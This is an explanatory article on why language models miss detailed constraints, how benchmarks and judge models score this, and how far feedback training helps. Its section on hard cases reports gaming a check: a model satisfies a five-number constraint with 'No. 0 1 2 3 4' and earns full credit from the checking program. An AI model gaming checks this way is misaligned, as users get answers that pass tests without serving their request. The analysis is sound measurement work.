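# Why language models fail at intricate or nuanced instructions, how the failure is measured, and how far feedback training repairs it

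## What counts as following an instruction

A language model is a program that generates text in reply to a written prompt. Instruction following is its ability to do the requested task in the requested way. Models often do the task, but not in that way. *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (2026) tested AI agents, which are models that carry out a task in several steps with software tools. Almost all of them reached the goal, often in more than 90% of tasks when they had a written guide, but their scores for following instructions along the way varied widely. This contrast may be partly because the tasks were too easy to reveal differences in how often strong models reach the goal. Ordinary users see the same pattern, though, when a chatbot writes a good email that is twice as long as they asked for.

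### A notice to tenants

Suppose a building manager pastes a plumber's work order into a chatbot. The order gives the contractor's name, the date and the hours of the work, 9 a.m. to 2 p.m. The manager then types:

> Write a notice to tenants about the water shutoff. Keep it to 120 to 150 words and calm in tone. Don't use the word "unfortunately" and don't name the contractor. If the shutoff will last more than four hours, offer bottled water.

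The first sentence is the request, the task the manager wants done. The rest sets five constraints, conditions the answer must meet. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* and measure the two separately. Response quality is how well the answer serves the request, and constraint satisfaction is whether it meets the conditions.

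Technical papers often write an instruction as a task description *x* plus a set of constraints *C* = {*c*₁, …, *c*ₙ}. *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025) and *VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) both count a model as following the instruction only if its answer satisfies every constraint in *C*. Under this definition, a 155-word notice that misses only the length constraint meets four of its five constraints but does not follow the instruction. Researchers therefore usually report the share of constraints met separately from the share of prompts with every constraint met. The strict definition fits how people use the answers, since the manager has to rewrite a notice that names the contractor, however good its tone.

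### Kinds of constraint

The word limit is a checkable constraint because a short program can count the words. Somebody has to read the notice to judge whether its tone is calm, so that is a semantic constraint. Most papers call checkable constraints hard and semantic ones soft. *IFDECORATOR* (2025), for example, classes "exactly 100 words" as hard and a specified emotional tone as soft. But *SEIF* (2026) includes word counts and sentence counts among its 25 "soft" types, so a reader has to check what each paper counts as soft before comparing their scores on soft constraints.

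The division matters because each kind of constraint needs its own verifier, the program or model that decides whether an answer meets it. Peng and colleagues showed verifiers pairs of answers in which one answer broke a constraint, and counted how often each verifier picked the better one. Program checks alone were right on 60.6% of pairs where the fault lay in a hard constraint and 13.2% where it lay in a soft one. A program that finds no fault in either answer has no basis for choosing, which probably explains why the second score is so far below 50%. The reasoning model QwQ-32B alone scored 31.5% on the hard constraints and 48.1% on the soft ones. The programs did better on hard constraints and the model on soft ones for an obvious reason: a program cannot judge tone, and a language model counts badly. Better judges have appeared since mid-2025, so the absolute figures will be out of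 date.

Even a semantic constraint, such as one on tone, is judged narrowly. *LsrIF* (2026) told its human annotators to ignore helpfulness, factual accuracy and grammar unless the constraint concerned them, to consider the whole answer when judging tone, and to mark partial compliance as failure. Under these rules, a notice that was supposed to sound calm, and does, meets the tone constraint even if it gives the wrong date.

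Negative constraints forbid something, as the manager does with "unfortunately" and the contractor's name. They are easy to check, but a forbidden thing can be absent for many reasons, so it is hard to tell whether the model left it out because of the instruction. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026), a study of recipe writing, runs into this problem because a banned ingredient may be missing from a dish that never called for it. If the manager hadn't pasted in the work order, the notice would have left out the contractor's name even without the ban.

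A conditional constraint applies only when a certain condition is met. The manager wants bottled water offered if the shutoff exceeds four hours, so the model has to work out that 9 a.m. to 2 p.m. is five hours to determine that the offer is required. It can fail by omitting the offer here or by including it for a three-hour shutoff. The verifier needs the same information, so a program that searches for "bottled water" gives the right verdict only if someone has already determined whether the condition is met.

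Implied constraints do not appear in the prompt. The manager did not ask for the notice to include the date and hours or to leave out invented phone numbers, but would be annoyed if it failed on either. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which describes how the AI company Anthropic wants its models to behave, calls these "background desiderata" and gives the example of a programmer who expects the model to stay in the programming language already in use. It says the model should read requests neither too literally nor too liberally. A user who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from, and a user who asks for an essay to flow better probably does not want its content changed. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the corresponding document from another developer, also tells the model to consider intent and context along with the literal wording. This guidance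 does not produce a list of constraints to check, and two sensible managers could disagree about what a notice obviously needs, so implied constraints are the hardest kind to score.

One condition can carry several of these labels. The ban on "unfortunately" is negative and checkable. The bottled-water clause is conditional and partly semantic, because mentioning bottled water is not the same as offering it. Other schemes sort constraints by subject. *EIFBENCH* (2025), for example, uses content, situation, style and format. These categories are useful for building a varied test, but they don't specify how to check the result.

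### Failures that look alike

If the notice comes back at 170 words, the model may have misunderstood the limit, or it may have understood the limit and still exceeded it. Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, gave seven models research briefs with five to eight firm constraints each, then pressed them over several turns to make their proposals more novel or more rigorous. At intervals, Kruthof asked the model to restate the constraints in a side copy of the conversation. In every run where the output limit did not cut the last restatement short, the model restated the constraints accurately, but many of the proposals departed from them. With Claude Opus 4.6 as judge (a language model that grades another's answers), the share of pressured runs that combined a correct restatement with a stretched or broken constraint ranged from 7.9%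 for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama 3.3 70B. With GPT-5.4 as judge, it ranged from 42.1% to 98.7%.

So the rate depends heavily on the judge, and under the Opus judge about nine in ten of these cases were stretches rather than outright breaches. The experiment rules out that the model had lost access to the constraints, but restating them proves a limited amount because the brief was still in the conversation and the model could copy it. Obeying a rule is also no evidence that a model can state it, since in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* training a model on example answers made it worse at reporting its constraint.

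Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, uses near misses to examine the same distinction. Each check gives both a pass or fail and a partial score, so a 48-word answer to a prompt that required 50 words fails but scores about 0.96. Llama 3.1 405B passed 46.4% of its constraints but averaged 74.6% on the partial scores. Vasileva interprets such a gap as a sign that the model understood the constraint but could not meet it. That is plausible for word counts, though a text may also earn some partial credit by chance.

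Lack of skill is a different trouble again. A model that cannot do arithmetic will get a sum wrong however obedient it is. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026) handles this by scoring whether an answer is of the right type separately from whether it is correct. On such a measure, a model that names the wrong city when a user asks for a country's capital has followed the instruction and failed the task. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, isolate the opposite case, a model that has the skill and ignores the instruction. They put the same multiple-choice question to a model twice, once asking for the correct option and once for an incorrect one. If *y* is the correct option, *ŷ* the model's choice under the normal instruction and *ŷ′* its choice under the altered one, their failure rate is

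P(*ŷ′* = *y* | *ŷ* = *y*),

the probability that the model gives the correct option against orders, counted only over questions it has shown it can answer. On a school reading test the rate was 95.7% for the smallest Qwen3.5 model, with 0.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), and 4.2% for the one with 27 billion. The small model could do the reading, since it chose the right option 70% of the time under the normal instruction. It went on choosing it when told to do otherwise.

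A model may also refuse. If the manager wanted the notice to promise safe drinking water and the work order warned of contamination, a model might decline to write that line. The refusal may be right or overcautious, but if the model declines openly, the manager knows what is missing. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to make clear when it is not helping, even if it doesn't give its reasons, rather than give a weaker answer while implying it is the best available. OpenAI has a similar rule that a model should say when it cannot fulfil an instruction, then carry out the rest if it can. Under both documents, leaving the line out without saying so is a failure to follow instructions.

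Lastly, some constraints cannot all be met. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) defines a conflict as a new instruction that no answer can satisfy together with the original one, such as "Respond in English" beside "Respond in French". The manager would create one by pasting in an office rule that every notice must have at least 200 words. The model would then have to miss one of the two limits, which is not its fault, but it should point out the conflict. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) planted contradictions in ordinary writing tasks, including an email of exactly five sentences that also had to have at least ten. When asked directly whether an instruction contained a conflict, Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved an F1 score (which penalises both missed conflicts and false alarms) of 87.3%. When asked to carry out the same kind of instruction, it alerted the user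 in only 45% of cases, which was still the best result. GPT-4o, an older model, did the task without mentioning the problem in 97.5% of cases with one or two conflicts.

Vasileva tests conflicting constraints in a separate experiment, using 444 prompts that provably have no solution. One pair of constraints bans the letter "e" and requires the word "telephone". The prompts measure a model's priorities by which constraint it drops, so the results must be kept separate from ordinary pass rates.

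### Two hard cases

A reply to the manager could be calm, run to 130 words, avoid both forbidden items, offer bottled water, and otherwise recount the history of the city's waterworks. Read literally, the formal definition counts this reply as following the instruction, because it satisfies every member of *C* and the definition does not require checking the request *x*.

An answer can meet a constraint without serving the request. Yoon and colleagues gave DeepSeek V4 Pro a request with an added condition that the answer contain exactly five numbers, and the model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4." The checking program gave full credit. Three judge models rated the reply 2.00 out of 10 for quality on average, against 9.33 for the model's answer to the same request without the condition, so the model was able to answer the request well. The definition should therefore require an answer to serve the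 request as well as meet every constraint. This makes the definition less precise, because quality comes in degrees and somebody has to decide how much is enough.

Deciding what counts as following an instruction is easier when the task has a right answer. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) takes answers that already solved a problem, turns five of their properties into constraints, and measures whether a model still solves the problem under those constraints. Because a successful answer already met the constraints, a drop in the success rate cannot mean that they made the problem unsolvable.

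The other hard case runs the opposite way. Suppose the work order says tenants should run their taps for five minutes before drinking, and explaining this properly takes the notice to 190 words. The model writes 190 words and the tenants are better off. By the definition it has failed, and the definition is right, even if the verdict seems ungenerous. The manager may have a reason for the limit that the model cannot see, such as a printed card of fixed size. Askell and Carlsmith reach the same view about a programmer who wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with: Claude can voice its concerns and should then try to fix it as asked. OpenAI compares the model to a conscientious employee who may push back politely but respects the user's final decision. For the manager, that means a notice within 150 words that squeezes the tap advice in, and a sentence after it suggesting a longer version.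 (A program that counts the words of the whole reply would mark this as too long, but then the program is at fault.)

The one exception is that OpenAI's document lets the model set aside an instruction it suspects is a mistake, such as one where the user has left out a "not". If the manager had typed "12 to 15 words" by mistake, following the instruction literally would help nobody. Telling a slip from a poor choice takes judgement, and the model can ask when a wrong guess would have serious consequences.

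### How a model produces and learns its answers

A language model writes a notice one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word, and its design doesn't guarantee that it plans the notice first. Given all the text so far, the network computes a score *z*ᵥ for every token *v* in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, p(*v*) = exp(*z*ᵥ) / Σᵤ exp(*z*ᵤ). The system picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats. The 150-word limit therefore has to influence hundreds of these choices, even though the limit is in words and the model produces tokens.

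Attention carries information from earlier text to the current position. For that position, the network computes a list of numbers called a query. For each token up to that point, it computes two more lists, a key and a value. It then averages the values, giving more weight to those whose keys better match the query, and passes the result to the next step. Many such operations run side by side and in successive layers. The design includes no separate list of constraints to check the output against. An instruction such as "Don't name the contractor" has an effect only if it influences the computation strongly enough at the point where the contractor's name would otherwise come next.

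Developers build this behaviour in stages. Pretraining teaches the network to predict the next token in a large body of text, which gives it knowledge and fluency but doesn't reliably make it follow instructions. It might continue the manager's prompt with another manager's prompt. *Position* (2025) therefore warns against treating a pretrained model's wrong answers as a lack of reasoning ability, since the model may not have been answering the question. Instruction tuning, often called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then trains the model on instructions paired with good answers. Preference training uses comparisons between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model on people's choices, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the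 language model directly on the compared pairs.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has the model write its own answers and rewards those that pass an automatic check. A program could check the tenant notice's length and whether it avoids "unfortunately", but it would need help to judge whether the tone is calm. Tülu 3, an open model that Peng and colleagues use for comparison, was trained with SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. All these stages shape a model through its outputs. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) concedes that this is a weakness, because a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in situations that training did not cover.

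That leaves three questions about the manager's notice. Why does a model that can write a good notice still run to 170 words or name the plumber? How can we tell how often this happens when programs cannot measure tone and judge models give conflicting ratings? Does training on feedback improve instruction following as a whole, or only the part that the feedback measures?

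## How instruction following is scored

To estimate how often a model would spoil a notice like the manager's, researchers give it hundreds of prompts with known constraints and check every answer. A set of prompts and its scoring method are together called a benchmark. Some benchmarks check answers with a program, which is exact but works for only a narrow range of constraints. Others use a judge model and a rubric, which is a list of yes/no criteria specific to each prompt. Rubrics can cover nearly anything a user might ask for, but the score then also depends on how good the judge is.

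### Checks by program

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) set the pattern for later benchmarks with IFEval, which they introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. Because human grading is slow and expensive and judge models can be wrong, they used only constraints that a short program can check. The 25 types include a minimum number of sentences, a forbidden word, a fixed closing phrase and a ban on commas. To make the 541 prompts, they attached one to three random constraints to a base request, used a language model to remove illogical combinations and reword the rest, and then edited each prompt by hand.

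Let *s*ᵢⱼ be 1 if the answer to prompt *i* meets constraint *j*, and 0 if it does not. With *N* prompts and *n*ᵢ constraints in prompt *i*, the two usual scores are

constraint-level pass rate = Σᵢ Σⱼ *s*ᵢⱼ / Σᵢ *n*ᵢ

task-level pass rate = (1/*N*) Σᵢ Πⱼ *s*ᵢⱼ

The product in the second formula is 1 only when the answer meets every constraint in the prompt. Zhou and colleagues call the two scores instruction-level and prompt-level accuracy.

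A program that checks for exact text can reject an answer that follows the instruction. If the prompt requires the ending "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that line in bold, the asterisks that mark bold type break the match. Zhou and colleagues therefore report a loose score beside the strict one. For the loose score, the program also tests copies of the answer with the asterisks, the first line, the last line, or any combination of these removed. The answer passes if any of the eight versions, including the original, passes. This keeps an opening such as "Sure, here it is:" from causing a failure. But it can also pass an answer that breaks the instruction, because deleting a line may bring an overlong answer under its limit, so they treat the loose score as a supplement. In November 2023, GPT-4 met 83.57% of the constraints and passed 76.89% of the prompts under strict scoring,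 against 85.37% and 79.30% under loose scoring. Google's smaller PaLM 2 S scored 55.76% and 43.07% under strict scoring.

### One notice, three verdicts

Suppose the model sends the manager a 157-word reply. It opens with "Here is a notice you can post in the lobby:" and closes with "Let me know if you want a shorter version." The notice between those lines is 138 words long, has a calm tone, and leaves out the contractor's name and the word "unfortunately". It should offer bottled water, but its only line about drinking water is "Bottled water is on sale at the corner shop." The checking program searches for the words "bottled water" and has no test for tone.

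| Constraint | Program, strict | Program, loose | Careful reader with a rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 to 150 words | fail (157) | pass (138) | pass |
| Calm tone | no check | no check | pass |
| No "unfortunately" | pass | pass | pass |
| Contractor not named | pass | pass | pass |
| Bottled water offered | pass | pass | fail |
| Constraints met | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 5 |
| Whole task | fail | pass | fail |

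The strict program fails the reply because of text outside the notice, which wouldn't matter to the manager, who would post only the notice. The loose program passes the reply, even though it tells tenants where to buy water instead of offering them any. The reader fails the reply for not offering water, which would matter to the manager.

If the reader judged a hundred replies like this one the same way, the constraint-level pass rate would be 80% and the task-level pass rate would be zero. If instead 80 replies were perfect and 20 broke all five constraints, both rates would be 80%. The constraint-level rate alone therefore doesn't show whether the manager could post most of the notices or none. The two rates are fairly close in GPT-4's IFEval results because each of those prompts has at most three constraints.

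### Unfamiliar constraints

IFEval soon stopped separating good models from mediocre ones. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) report in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* that by July 2025 many models scored above 80%, some with as few as two billion parameters. They suspected that developers had trained for IFEval's 25 constraint types. The technical report on Nemotron-4 340B provides some public evidence for this, as it describes training data that combines synthetic instructions with constraints from IFEval's list.

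The researchers built IFBench, a benchmark with 58 new constraint types. Some came from users who described constraints they had tried on chatbots, and the researchers wrote others to test basic skills such as counting and copying. One requires the response to contain two statements for every question. The researchers added one or two constraints to each of 300 previously unreleased prompts from real users, and people checked that each combination made sense. In a second version, the exchange has three turns, and the model must rewrite an earlier answer to fit a constraint.

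Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50% on IFBench. The eight-billion-parameter Tülu 3 scored 82.4% on IFEval but only 28.9% on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues interpret the drop as overfitting, meaning that the models had learned the familiar constraint types rather than the general skill. That can't be the whole explanation, because they also chose the new constraints to be difficult, and a model trained on neither set would probably do worse on the harder one. Their training experiments are better evidence of overfitting, because adding more of IFEval's constraint types to the training data raised IFEval scores but changed IFBench scores much less.

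A program-checked score depends heavily on the choice of tasks. In *When Models Can't Follow*, Young, Gillins and Matthews (2025) gave 20 short prompts to 256 models on a single day in October 2025. The overall pass rate was 43.7%, but it was 66.9% on prompts that tested compliance with constraints and 12.0% on those that involved manipulating strings of letters. The letter prompts test spelling skill as well as instruction following.

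Even an exact check may cover little of what the user wanted. In one IFEval prompt, the user asks who built the first artificial ice rink and requests the name, the location and the year in fewer than 487 words. The program checks only the word limit, so "I don't know" would pass. DeepSeek's reply of five bare numbers was a more extreme case of the same problem.

### Breaking a prompt into criteria

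Surge AI, a company that supplies human-written data to AI developers, argues that judge models are now good enough to grade answers on simple criteria. A judge can read a list of restaurants and decide whether they are all vegetarian, which a short program can't easily do. Surge AI sells rubrics, so it has a commercial interest in them, but it is right that judges can check a wider range of criteria than short programs can. Splitting a prompt into small questions also lets a researcher see which part the model missed.

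InFoBench, by Qin and colleagues, has 500 prompts with human-written criteria and reports the share of criteria that a model's answers meet. It is one of three benchmarks from 2024 that developed this method. *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the method with a prompt for two grammatical sentences without the letter "e". The three criteria are exactly two sentences, no letter "e", and correct grammar and words. A small model answered, "Sunlight glows on a still pond. A fox hops near a lone tree." Human annotators marked the first and third criteria as met and the second as broken, since "near", "lone" and "tree" all contain an "e". The answer meets two thirds of the criteria.

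FollowBench, by Jiang and colleagues, starts with a base request and adds constraints one step at a time to find the level at which a model starts to fail. The constraints concern content, situation, style, format or a pattern set by examples, and strong language models grade the responses, according to *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026). ComplexBench, by Wen and colleagues, tests different ways of combining constraints. Some apply together, some form a chain in which each step depends on the last, and some apply only under a certain condition. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) notes that ComplexBench checks some criteria with programs and others with a judge, which makes sense because judges are bad at counting.

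### AdvancedIF

The most thorough rubric benchmark of this kind is probably *AdvancedIF*. He, Li and colleagues (2025), most of them at Meta, noticed that other benchmarks relied on language models to write the prompts, the rubrics or both, so they had human experts, hired through Surge AI, write all 1,645 dialogues and their rubrics. The same person wrote a prompt and its criteria (up to 20) so the rubric would reflect what the writer meant, and other people reviewed it over several rounds. The writers avoided ambiguous requests and ones that mainly tested factual knowledge.

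The dialogues fall into three categories. In 402 of them, the user makes a single request with at least six instructions, about things such as tone, length, spelling, what to leave out and conditions that depend on each other. Another 736 test carried context, meaning that the last answer must follow instructions from earlier in the conversation. These average 7.7 turns. The remaining 507 average 11.2 turns and have a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from whoever deploys the model. The rubric covers only the final answer in every case.

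A rubric from the same project shows how specific the criteria are. The user asks for five to eight hikes in the Ozarks, ordered from shortest to longest, with the time for each in a set format. Two trails from the previous answer must be replaced, and each trail name must be bold, italic and underlined. The model's answer met six of the seven criteria, but its trail names were only bold. AdvancedIF gives no partial credit, so such an answer would score zero.

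These are the results from late 2025, with OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge. Each figure is the percentage of dialogues in which the answer met every criterion.

| Model | Single complex request | Carried context | System prompt | Average | Average with minimal thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.9 | 73.9 | 72.8 | 77.9 | 75.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4 | 73.3 | 67.3 | 74.7 | 74.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.5 | 67.1 | 59.5 | 68.4 | 60.9 |
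| Claude 4 Sonnet | 75.9 | 61.8 | 53.8 | 63.8 | 58.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.1 | 57.1 | 59.4 | 62.9 | – |

Most models did worst on system prompts, but those dialogues also have the most criteria, averaging 9.8, against 7.4 for single requests and 6.1 for carried context. If each criterion had the same independent chance *p* of passing, the task-level pass rate with *n* criteria would be *p*ⁿ. Solving for GPT-5 gives a *p* of about 98% for single requests, 97% for system prompts and 95% for carried context. The assumption is crude, since some prompts are harder than others, but the estimates suggest that longer rubrics explain much of the low system-prompt score, and that instructions from earlier in a conversation are the hardest to keep following.

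Small gaps in the table could be due to chance. With 402 dialogues, GPT-5's score of 86.9% has a margin of error of about three points either way. The larger gaps are less likely to be due to chance, as is the contrast with IFEval, on which Meta's Llama 4 Maverick averaged 89.9%, compared with 51.4% on AdvancedIF.

Part of that contrast comes from how He and colleagues chose the prompts. They kept only those on which a model had failed. This removes prompts that every model would pass, which is sensible in a test meant to separate strong models, but it means that GPT-5's 77.9% is not an estimate of how often it satisfies ordinary users. Suppose half of all prompts are easy, with a 10% chance of failure, and half are hard, with a 50% chance. A model would fail 30% of them overall. If researchers keep only the prompts it failed, five in six will be hard, and the same model would fail about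 43% on a second attempt. The selection also puts the model used to choose the prompts, and perhaps its close relatives, at a disadvantage because it collects their particular weaknesses, and a model with different weaknesses may look better than it is.

### How far to trust the judge

Researchers usually test a judge by comparing its verdicts with people's. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026), a GPT-4o-mini judge had agreement scores of 0.82 and 0.83 with two human experts, whose agreement score with each other was 0.94. The study takes this as a sign of high reliability. But if the scores are shares of matching verdicts, the judge disagreed with each expert about three times as often as the experts disagreed with each other. Errors also accumulate in a task-level score. A judge that is right on 82% of criteria would judge all five of the manager's constraints correctly only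 37% of the time, if its errors were independent.

Agreement figures can also make a judge look better than it is, because most answers meet most of their constraints. Lee and colleagues had people label 653 constraints as met, partly met or not met. People labelled 555 of them as met, so a judge that always answered "met" would be 85.0% accurate. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most accurate judge they tested, scored 85.8%, and GPT-5.2 without reasoning scored only 77.5%. Their fairer measure, macro-F1, gives each of the three labels equal weight. Always answering "met" would score about 0.31 on this measure, and the best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning, scored 0.637. So the judges do detect failures, but they miss many. They were especially poor at recognising partly met constraints, which an all-or-nothing rule counts as failures, and labelled them as met more often than as partly met.

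AdvancedIF's judge, o3-mini, may also be too lenient. When He and colleagues compared it with human graders on a separate set of answers, its F1 score was 0.723. Excessive strictness could explain only part of that disagreement. A judge that wrongly failed 3% of met criteria would reject about a fifth of perfect answers to a seven-criterion prompt, but o3-mini rejected only 13.1% of GPT-5's answers to prompts with about that many criteria. Its errors on strong models are therefore probably passes that a person would have refused, so the true scores are probably somewhat lower than those in the table.

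A judge's accuracy also depends on how the faulty answers were produced. *SEQUOR* (2026) tested four judges on answers that Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.2 had written deliberately, one to satisfy a constraint and one to violate it, and concluded that models can judge single constraints reliably. But a model that breaks a rule on purpose usually breaks it plainly, while the failures that matter in practice are harder to spot.

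Pan and colleagues used ordinary answers from open models for this reason. They collected criteria from existing benchmarks, including AdvancedIF, and kept only those on which four judge models had disagreed at first. If the four agreed after looking at a criterion on its own, it went into an easy set. If they still disagreed, two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, reviewed their arguments, and the criteria on which those two agreed went into a hard set. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on met and on unmet criteria, so guessing scores 50%. AdvancedIF's judge, o3-mini, scored 87.2% on the easy set and 70.2% on the hard set. GPT-4o, long a common choice of judge, fell from 84.4% to 56.0%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 55.7% on the hard set. o3 scored highest on the hard set, at 84.8%, but it had helped decide the right answers.

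These figures make judges look worse than they are in daily use, because they leave out the undisputed criteria. The reference labels are also imperfect. People who checked 160 of them agreed with 85%. But the figures do show how unreliable a popular judge can be in close cases, and those cases can change a published result. Pan and colleagues had three judges grade the same set of answers from one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When the judges graded the whole list of criteria in one pass without reasoning, the pass rate was 80% with GPT-4o as the judge and 55% with GPT-5.1. That gap is bigger than the one between the best and worst models in the AdvancedIF table.

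When the judges took one criterion at a time and gave reasons before the verdict, the range narrowed to between 62% and 74%. On a sample of the disputed criteria, GPT-4.1's balanced accuracy rose from 63.4% with the whole list and no reasoning to 82.2% with both changes. Judging this way takes a separate call for every criterion. Some criteria are better checked by programs. GPT-4o was right on only 61.3% of criteria about order, such as sorting hikes from shortest to longest.

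A judge may give different verdicts on the same answer. Lee and colleagues had each judge grade the same answers five times, with the usual randomness in its output. Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning changed its verdict on 2.9% of constraints, GPT-5.2 with reasoning on 14.7%, and the small Llama 3.2 3B on 35.4%. Reasoning improved macro-F1 for all four models tested with and without reasoning, but three of the four became less consistent between runs. Reordering the constraints or the parts of the grading prompt also changed some verdicts.

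Other biases consistently favour certain kinds of answer. Lee and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges favoured better-written answers even when those answers followed the instruction less well, and other work in which judges favoured text resembling their own output. They suspect the second bias in their own results, where the judge Qwen3.5-4B did surprisingly well on answers by another Qwen model. When comparing models, such biases are worse than random error because a longer test will not average them out.

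### Scores in 2026

IFBench was a frontier benchmark for about a year. On 11 May 2026, Ai2 (2026), which built it, wrote that it had not saturated. Grok 4.20 led with 82.9%, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 77.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 75.9%, while the leading Claude models scored between 54.3% and 58.6%. Five weeks later, Artificial Analysis (2026), the independent testing company that measured those scores, removed IFBench from its overall index "due to saturation", though it planned to keep testing new models on it.

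A gap of more than 24 points between Grok and Claude doesn't look like saturation, but the company may have meant that the top scores had stopped moving. In late 2026 Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* page had Grok 4.3 in first place with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9% each. The top score had risen only 0.4 points since May, or about one prompt in 300. All three models were available by mid-June, and no later model tested by the company had beaten them. It isn't clear from the scores whether the remaining 17% are very hard constraints or faulty checks.

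The Claude results are odd because Claude Opus 4.7 was near the top of Artificial Analysis's general index at the time. The company's Declan Jackson told Ai2 that developers concentrate their training on coding and tool use, and that instruction following rarely improves as a by-product. His explanation is consistent with scores clustering by developer, but they could also cluster this way if only some developers had trained on constraints like IFBench's.

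The highest score on the *AdvancedIF* leaderboard run by Mercor, a company in the evaluation business, is 86.7%, nearly nine points above GPT-5's average in late 2025. Models have probably improved, but changing the judge can also change scores, so the two figures are comparable only if the same judge graded both in the same way.

Newer tests apply the same all-or-nothing rule to professional work. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) described a test in which models draw evidence from 4,592 pages of text, tables, charts and footnotes. The test grades the answers on 1,275 criteria written by experts, and a task counts only if the answer meets every criterion for it. Such scores are closer to what an employer cares about, but they also depend on knowledge and careful reading, so a failure no longer shows whether the model lacked one of these or didn't follow the instructions.

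### From a high score to a reliable model

Developers publish these scores as evidence that a model will do what it is told. The argument has several premises, which they seldom state:

1. The benchmark's constraints resemble those that users set.
2. The verifier's verdicts are correct.
3. The model passes because it can follow constraints in general, and not because it has practised these types.
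4. An answer that passes also serves the request.
5. A model that passes a prompt once will pass it again, including when the user words it differently.

**Therefore:** a model with a high score follows instructions reliably.

IFEval and IFBench only weakly resemble real use. Their requests may be realistic, and IFBench takes its requests from real conversations, but a program has to be able to check the constraints. Few building managers, for example, want two statements for every question. AdvancedIF is much closer to real use because people wrote its instructions with a purpose in mind, although they were paid experts looking for prompts that a model would fail.

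The premise that verdicts are correct holds well for program checks, apart from edge cases such as the bold postscript. Judges are usually correct in plain cases, but they err often enough in close ones to change a ranking. A benchmark that satisfies one of the two premises well therefore tends to satisfy the other badly.

IFBench showed that IFEval scores were not reliable evidence of general skill at following instructions. IFBench itself was good evidence of that skill in July 2025 because its constraints were new. They have been public since then, so a high score today could come from general skill or from practice on those constraints. Only another unfamiliar set of constraints could distinguish the two, and it too would become weaker evidence once it was public.

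Passing a program check is no evidence that a response serves the request, as the ice-rink prompt shows. Passing a rubric is evidence only to the extent that the rubric's writer included criteria for quality. The effect of training on such checks is a bigger concern, because a model rewarded for passing will learn to give answers that pass without helping the user.

Benchmarks usually report an average score, which can hide inconsistency. If a model passes 90% of tasks and its failures are independent, someone who sends it ten prompts a day would see no failures on about 35% of days. A model that passes a prompt once may also fail when the prompt is lightly reworded. IFEval++, a variant of IFEval, was designed to test for this.

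So even a very high score doesn't support the conclusion. A low score on a program-checked test is more informative, because few of these weaknesses can produce one. A model that scores 55% on IFBench breaks clear, checkable constraints in nearly half of the prompts. It could still get the manager's notice right, since a word limit and two forbidden items are much more familiar than most IFBench constraints.

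## Meeting many requirements at once

The manager can post the notice only if the model meets all five constraints in the same answer. A model can be good at each one and still often produce a notice the manager can't post, because every constraint is another chance to fail.

### The arithmetic of joint success

Suppose, as in the estimates from AdvancedIF's scores, that a model meets each constraint with the same independent probability *p*. The probabilities multiply, so its chance of meeting all *k* is

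P(all *k* met) = *p*ᵏ

At *p* = 0.95, this gives 0.77 for five constraints and 0.66 for eight, so a model that misses one constraint in 20 fails about a third of eight-constraint prompts. To pass 90% of these prompts, a model needs a *p* of 0.9^(1/8), or about 0.987, which allows one miss in every 76 constraints.

The formula also gives the number of constraints at which a model passes half its prompts, which is log 0.5 / log *p*. This is about 3 when *p* is 0.8, 7 when it is 0.9, 14 when it is 0.95 and 69 when it is 0.99. When misses are rare, halving the miss rate roughly doubles this number.

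Real constraints differ in difficulty, so the general formula for the chance of meeting all of them is the product *p*₁*p*₂…*p*ₖ, which can't exceed its smallest factor. If a model met four of the manager's constraints 98% of the time and the word limit 60% of the time, it would get 55% of notices right. Meeting the other four every time would raise that only to 60%.

All this assumes that *p* stays the same as the list of constraints grows, and that misses are independent. Neither assumption quite holds.

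### From one constraint to twelve

The most detailed measurement of this decline is Vasileva's Constraint Saturation Evaluation (CSE), published in August 2026, which also supplied the near-miss scores described earlier. It gave 15 models 4,527 prompts, most of which combined a topic with one to 12 constraints drawn from 36 types. One four-constraint prompt asks for an essay on renewable energy that avoids the letter "e", has three paragraphs of at least two sentences, uses no word longer than eight letters, and includes "solar", "carbon" and "wind". A program discards combinations that no answer could satisfy, which make up about 98% of random draws at 12 constraints. The settings for each type, such as the range of word counts, are the same however many constraints a prompt has.

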